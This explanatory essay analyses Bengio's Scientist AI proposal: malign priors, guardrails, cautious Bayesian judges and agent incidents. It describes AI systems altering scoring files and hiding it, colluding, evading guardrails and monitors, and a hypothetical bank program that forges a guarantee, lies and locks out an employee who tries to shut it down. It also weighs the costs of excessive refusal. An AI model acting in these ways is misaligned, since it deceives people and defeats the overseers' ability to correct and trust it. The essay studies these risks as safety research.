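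Cole Wyeth moved some way towards accepting the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior describes a predictor outside the world and gives no special weight to the possibility that the predictor is running on a computer inside the world. Any real predictor is part of the world, so this is a mistake, which Wyeth thinks an attacker might be able to exploit. He still had many reservations. A commenter on his post wrote that no robot could run the exact calculation, and that the argument may or may not apply to an approximation.

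A comment on *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* defends the idealisation. The commenter argues that if we don't know how a capable system will approximate the prior, it is reasonable to assume a good approximation and revise the theory if real methods turn out to share some bias, such as a preference for fast programs. The commenter doubts that real methods have this preference, since good theories in physics can be extremely slow to compute.

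The approximation reply seems stronger for any network that people could train soon. Such a network can't simulate a universe until its inhabitants evolve, so it would have to guess what they would want it to predict. The argument is therefore a weak reason to fear a particular trained model, but a better reason to doubt that the exact posterior is a safe ideal.

### What Bengio and his co-authors say about hidden agents

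Scientist AI's proposed prior also favours short descriptions, and it gives every causal model a probability above zero, so it can't exclude models that contain scheming agents. Bengio and colleagues offer three reasons not to worry. Under a broad prior, models elaborate enough to contain a difficult harmful plan should be a small part of the whole. If an explanation involving a hidden agent came to dominate, people could find it by asking for the Predictor's explanations. And if the posterior gave substantial probability to a malicious agent, it would also give a higher probability to harm, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

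The third reason holds for an ordinary villain, who does harm inside the world that the model describes. If the evidence suggests that somebody is poisoning wells, the posterior probability of poisoning should rise. But Christiano's agents control the model's predictions, including those of harm, and would use that control to make a dangerous answer look safe.

The pipe coating example shows how much weight the agents would need. Suppose the honest model gives a 20% chance of illness if the scaffold releases the answer, and the captured model gives 1%. If the captured model is four bits shorter, it has 16 times the weight, the average is 2.1%, and the guardrail still withholds the answer. If it is five bits shorter, the average falls to 1.6% and the guardrail releases it. The agents need about 97% of the total weight to succeed, and a lead of only five bits provides it.

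The safety theorem doesn't help, because it measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities. Training penalises a Predictor for giving the hidden agents more weight than the posterior does, but if the posterior itself gives them that weight, a Predictor that reports it has zero loss. This leaves the second reason, that people could discover the agents by reading the explanations, which depends on the Explainer putting the idea into words and somebody taking it seriously.

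### Testing beliefs against statements

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that today's language models already represent what is true, because doing so is useful, and then distort it in their output. Bengio agreed. He assumes that reasoning about how things really are helps a lot with prediction, and he relies on the same assumption when he expects Scientist AI's hidden variables to come to represent facts.

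The MASK benchmark from the first section is relevant to the second half of Wiblin's suggestion, but it treats a model's answer to a neutral prompt as the model's belief. A human simulator that gave the expert consensus both neutrally and under pressure would get a perfect score, even if its internal activity represented that consensus as wrong.

Besides fine-tuning existing models, LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch on contextualized data. Bengio said in the interview that in both cases the researchers would check whether the models become more honest without becoming less capable.

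To test whether the Predictor interprets factual statements correctly, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it pairs of questions that differ in one respect. A tester might ask for the probability that a compound is poisonous and then for the probability that a certain author would say it is. The answers should differ when the author is unreliable. Other tests would check whether the Predictor handles paraphrases, contradictions and implications correctly, and whether it can use factual statements in subjects where its training data contained almost only people's claims.

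These tests could expose a Predictor that confuses facts with what particular people say. They are less likely to expose one that reports a consistent expert consensus, because that consensus, like the truth, stays the same under paraphrase and differs from what unreliable authors would write.

To catch that Predictor, researchers would need a subject on which the experts were wrong and the measurements already existed. They could train it on records from before the experts changed their minds, including the raw readings, and then ask it about both the disputed fact and the results of experiments that nobody had yet done. If it predicted the results correctly but still gave the experts' wrong answer about the fact, it would be a human simulator.

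## What happens when people and programs act on the answers?

Suppose the Predictor passes that test and reports what it believes about the world. People will act on its answers, and they will write programs that act on them before anyone reads them. An honest predictor can then help deceive people even if all its answers are true.

### A program that acts on forecasts

A bank manager wants to prevent a run, so he writes a short program. It lists possible actions and queries the Predictor for the probability that the bank survives the month after each one. It carries out the action with the highest probability of survival, records the result and starts again.

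| Action | Chance that the bank survives | Chance that the bank survives and the program deceives nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70% | 70% |
| Publish the audited accounts | 85% | 85% |
| Send depositors a forged government guarantee | 95% | 0% |

The program sends the forgery. The next morning a journalist asks whether the guarantee is genuine, and the program runs again. It answers "yes" because that gives the bank a better chance than "no". The Predictor has no stake in the bank, and all its forecasts were honest. If anyone had asked, it would have reported that the letter would deceive the depositors.

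The goal is in the instruction to choose the largest number in the first column. If an enemy of the bank changed "largest" to "smallest", the same Predictor would help ruin the bank. As with the guardrail's rules, LawZero wants this instruction in code that people can audit. But an auditor who reads "maximise the chance that the bank survives" will not find the forgery or learn what the program does when an employee tries to switch it off. If the bank is more likely to survive with the program running, the program's best action may be to lock the employee out.

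In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio suggested asking for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The last column of the table gives this probability, and a program that used it would publish the accounts. The fix works here because someone thought of deception in advance, but it would not stop the program from openly locking out the employee.

### Would people settle for a tool?

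In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very capable AI might not need such a loop. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. The software does not try to maximise a "utility", so it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" like this and an "agent" that carries out its own plans.

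Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and classed a general-purpose Google Maps as a kind of oracle that produces plans. The comparison with route planning is weaker for such a system. Drivers know what matters about a route and can see most of it on the screen, but a patient given a plan for curing a disease doesn't know which of its many effects to examine.

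Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that tool AIs would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe. The economic reason is that a program advising a share trader has to wait for the trader to read the advice, and by then a rival's program has already bought the shares. Agents should also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and which calculations to spend time on should learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

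Both arguments show that a tool's owners would have a reason to turn it into an agent, not that the tool itself is dangerous. The bank manager needed only a few lines of code to do this. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, demand for agents was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently. Bengio accepted that the world is demanding and building agents, and said he could have explained the plan better. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, although his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) already presented them as a possible path to safe agents.

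### Can the agent keep the predictor's guarantees?

Bengio claimed in 2026 that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety also works for an agent built from it. The main threat is that the agent's policy, the part that proposes actions, could learn to get past the guardrail.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. A policy that proposes one harmful action without regard to the guardrail has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved. A policy that searches through 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that will pass, if the guardrail's errors are independent. Reinforcement learning on the guardrail's past decisions could teach a policy to search this way.

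Bengio regards the fully adversarial case as hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes using one network to answer both the policy questions, about which actions to take, and the guardrail questions, about the probability of harm. Developers would control how the network learns to answer each kind, so they could keep the policy from optimising hard where the harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate how far off its own probabilities might be, so that the scaffold could refuse an action when the possible error was too large.

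This should remove the contest between policy and guardrail, but the two will share their mistakes. If the network wrongly classifies a pipe coating as safe, it may both recommend and approve it. Bengio said the agent, like the Predictor, would have only an exponentially small probability of achieving a harmful goal that an untrained network could not achieve by luck. The June 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, and no proof for the agent appears to be public.

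Wiblin also raised the worry that an oracle would be less intelligent because it can't run experiments. Bengio replied that a good predictor can work out which experiments are worth running. For example, if a well has a one-in-ten chance of containing arsenic, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The test kit from the first section would remove 0.145 bits on average, and an error-free laboratory test would remove all of it. A scaffold could choose experiments by comparing how much uncertainty each is expected to remove. But giving the water to volunteers for a year might be nearly as informative as the laboratory test, so a program that only seeks knowledge needs a guardrail too.

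Learning to predict may also prepare a system poorly for practical work. Wiblin recalled language models that knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio would train the system on records of what it and other agents did and what happened next. It would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from its own experience. This complicates the safety case, because customers judge an agent by its results, but developers must not select Predictors by theirs.

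### How cautious should a judge of actions be?

Bengio first wants to develop Scientist AI as a monitor that checks the actions proposed by someone else's AI, a use he and his colleagues suggested in 2025. Companies already have such monitors, but according to Bengio, some are small networks that a cleverer agent could fool, and others are full-size language models that may themselves be dishonest. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which he understood to be using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. A Scientist AI would at least be trained differently from the agent it checks.

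Such a judge will often be unsure which theory of the world is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, the others may outweigh the one who is right, but it can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the most pessimistic forecast.

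Suppose the evidence gives one theory a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. The first predicts that an action will do no harm, and the second gives harm a probability of 0.5. The average risk is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

while the cautious estimate is 0.5. A guardrail that refuses anything above 0.2 would allow the action on the first figure and refuse it on the second.

With many theories, the judge can't listen to every eccentric, so it needs a rule for which ones count as plausible. The paper ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The second theory here holds 0.1 of a total of 1, so it counts for any α up to 0.1. The bound is then

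true risk of harm ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory that counts

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, this holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes that the theories considered include the true one, with a prior weight above zero. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and it uses the exact posterior weights, which a neural network could only approximate. Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so designers have to guess a safe α. If that weight is one in 1,000 and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below one in 20,000.

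The paper also gives a simpler rule for independent observations. The judge multiplies each theory's weight by the risk it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0 and 0.05, so this estimate is also 0.5. But if the first theory predicted a risk of 0.06, its product would be 0.054, and the estimate would fall to 0.06 even though the average risk had gone up. The rule's guarantee holds only after an unspecified amount of data, once the true theory dominates.

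The first kind of caution helps with a problem from the previous section. One theory might define harm by what actually happens and another by what the instruments record. The two agree until somebody tampers with the instruments, so earlier data can't distinguish them, and an average could give nearly all its weight to the wrong one. With a small enough α, the judge very probably keeps using both theories, and if the right one counts tampering as harm, the judge can flag the first attempt.

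### What refusals cost

Suppose the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are accurate and an agent proposes 1,000 actions like the one above, each in a separate situation. The second theory is right about 100 of them, and 50 of those do harm. A judge that refuses all 1,000 prevents 50 harmful actions but also blocks 950 harmless ones. Refusing them all makes sense if the harm is a poisoned village, but not if it is a late delivery.

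Adding theories makes the problem worse, because some will predict harm from safe actions. The paper warns that simple theories of this kind may remain consistent with any amount of data. It lists excessive caution as the first open problem and suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent aimed for high payouts, but a payout above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values of α in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

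A guardrail that used the true theory also allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. The games lasted up to 25 steps, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The guardrail in the 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues compares the Predictor's averaged probabilities, so this bound doesn't apply to it. It may still reject many requests. Bengio expects that in subjects with too little evidence, the Predictor's probabilities will stay well away from 0 and 1, which will lead the guardrail to reject requests. He considers this the right kind of humility. But a company whose agent stops in every unfamiliar situation may look for a guardrail that rejects fewer requests.

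### Is it sound, affordable and soon enough?

According to Wiblin, critics argue that Scientist AI wouldn't be so technically solid in practice. They also argue that it may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced systems improve so fast and cost so much to match.

Bengio concedes that developers who only fine-tune an existing model lose the guarantees, though he thinks the result would probably be fine. A drop in benchmark scores would not show that the new objective had made such a model less capable, because most open models in LawZero's early experiments scored lower after a little fine-tuning on anything. This was probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks.

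On cost, Bengio argues that Scientist AI can use the same networks, training methods and raw text as current models. Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable monitor would double the computing bill. Bengio roughly agreed, but thought a guardrail could be cheaper because it specialises in predicting harm. The full agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, and Bengio said his organisation could not afford that much.

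LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by the time of Yoshua Bengio's April 2026 interview. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), according to The Times of Israel's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. That should pay for the proof of concept he described, but he estimated that a full-scale model would cost billions. He hopes that good results from small models will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one.

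Wiblin said that if Scientist AI were more capable as well as safer, he would expect the companies to be investing in it already. Bengio replied that they hadn't seen the mathematics, which he published two months later, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing systems. The first explanation no longer applies now that the mathematics is public, so continued lack of interest from the companies would be some evidence against Bengio's view.

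On timing, Bengio said that a fine-tuned guardrail could come first, reducing some of the risk and allowing more time for the rest of the work. Wiblin put the case for working on existing systems instead. If patches can cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio answered that even a 1% risk is unacceptable to him and that people should try both, since his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the research any more likely to finish in time.

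### Harm from true answers

Bengio says the guarantee covers harm the AI does of its own accord, not harm done by people who misuse it. Someone could remove the guardrail or tell an agent to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical solution to loss of control. To address the risk of a power grab, he wants a treaty in which countries promise to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits.

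Greater accuracy makes some misuse easier, because someone planning a poisoning gets more help from an honest predictor than from a dishonest one. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an article about that year's International AI Safety Report, says the report found that AI's scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons and that people increasingly used AI in real cyberattacks.

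The guardrail should refuse an obvious request for a recipe for a poison. But a user could split the recipe into twenty questions about solvents and temperatures, and ask each from a different account. Any one answer would hardly change the probability of harm, because students and factories need the same facts. The Predictor could detect the danger only if its input included the other nineteen questions. A stricter limit on the probability of harm would stop more poisoners but also turn away more students, and Bengio says society has to choose where to set it.

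Honest users face a different difficulty when the answer is a plan they can't check. Suppose the bank manager receives a 400-page plan for reforming his bank. He can ask the Predictor whether any depositor would lose money under it, and he can trust the reply, which he couldn't do if it came from a scheming planner. But he has to think of the question. If he asks only about depositors, he might not learn that the plan would bankrupt the town's other bank.

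How a program selected the plan also matters. Suppose it has 10,000 candidates and asks the Predictor how likely the manager is to approve each one. The best plans include some unwelcome news, so they score 80%, while five bad plans that flatter him score 99%. The program shows him one of those five. Every forecast was honest, but by choosing the highest score, the program picked one of the plans most likely to fool him.

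### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an opinion article by Bengio (2026), called that year's cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control of AI. Two days later, Bengio's post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributed those incidents to how companies train their models.

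Bengio suggests that models absorb goals from the text they imitate, and that reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. Because staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, a system trained to reach goals may come to seek both without being asked. Agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to communicate and cooperate. These are hypotheses, and Bengio expects the behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change the training.

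*Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (TuttoTech, 2026) summarises the evidence Bengio takes from the Hugging Face investigation. The agents found out how to alter the files that determined whether they had succeeded, and in their private reasoning they described this as a way to understand the scoring and hide their actions better. Some gave up reward they could expect for themselves to help other agents. Bengio compares correcting such behaviours one at a time to whack-a-mole, and names Scientist AI among the alternatives.

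No published reply seems to dispute his explanation directly. In the April interview, though, Wiblin said most people entering technical AI safety had chosen to improve monitoring and patches, so they presumably think current methods can be made safe enough. The incidents are a reason to doubt today's patches, but they are weaker evidence for Scientist AI, because none involved such a system and because imitation, reinforcement learning and poor security were all present at once.

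The bank manager's program also shows that changing the predictor's training wouldn't remove every cause. Suppose someone builds an agent from an honest Predictor and gives it the goal of getting a win recorded in a hacking contest. If altering the score file is the surest way to do that, the Predictor will predict so, and the agent will alter the file. The designers could still ask whether this was cheating and get an honest answer, but they would have to build that question into the agent before the contest began.
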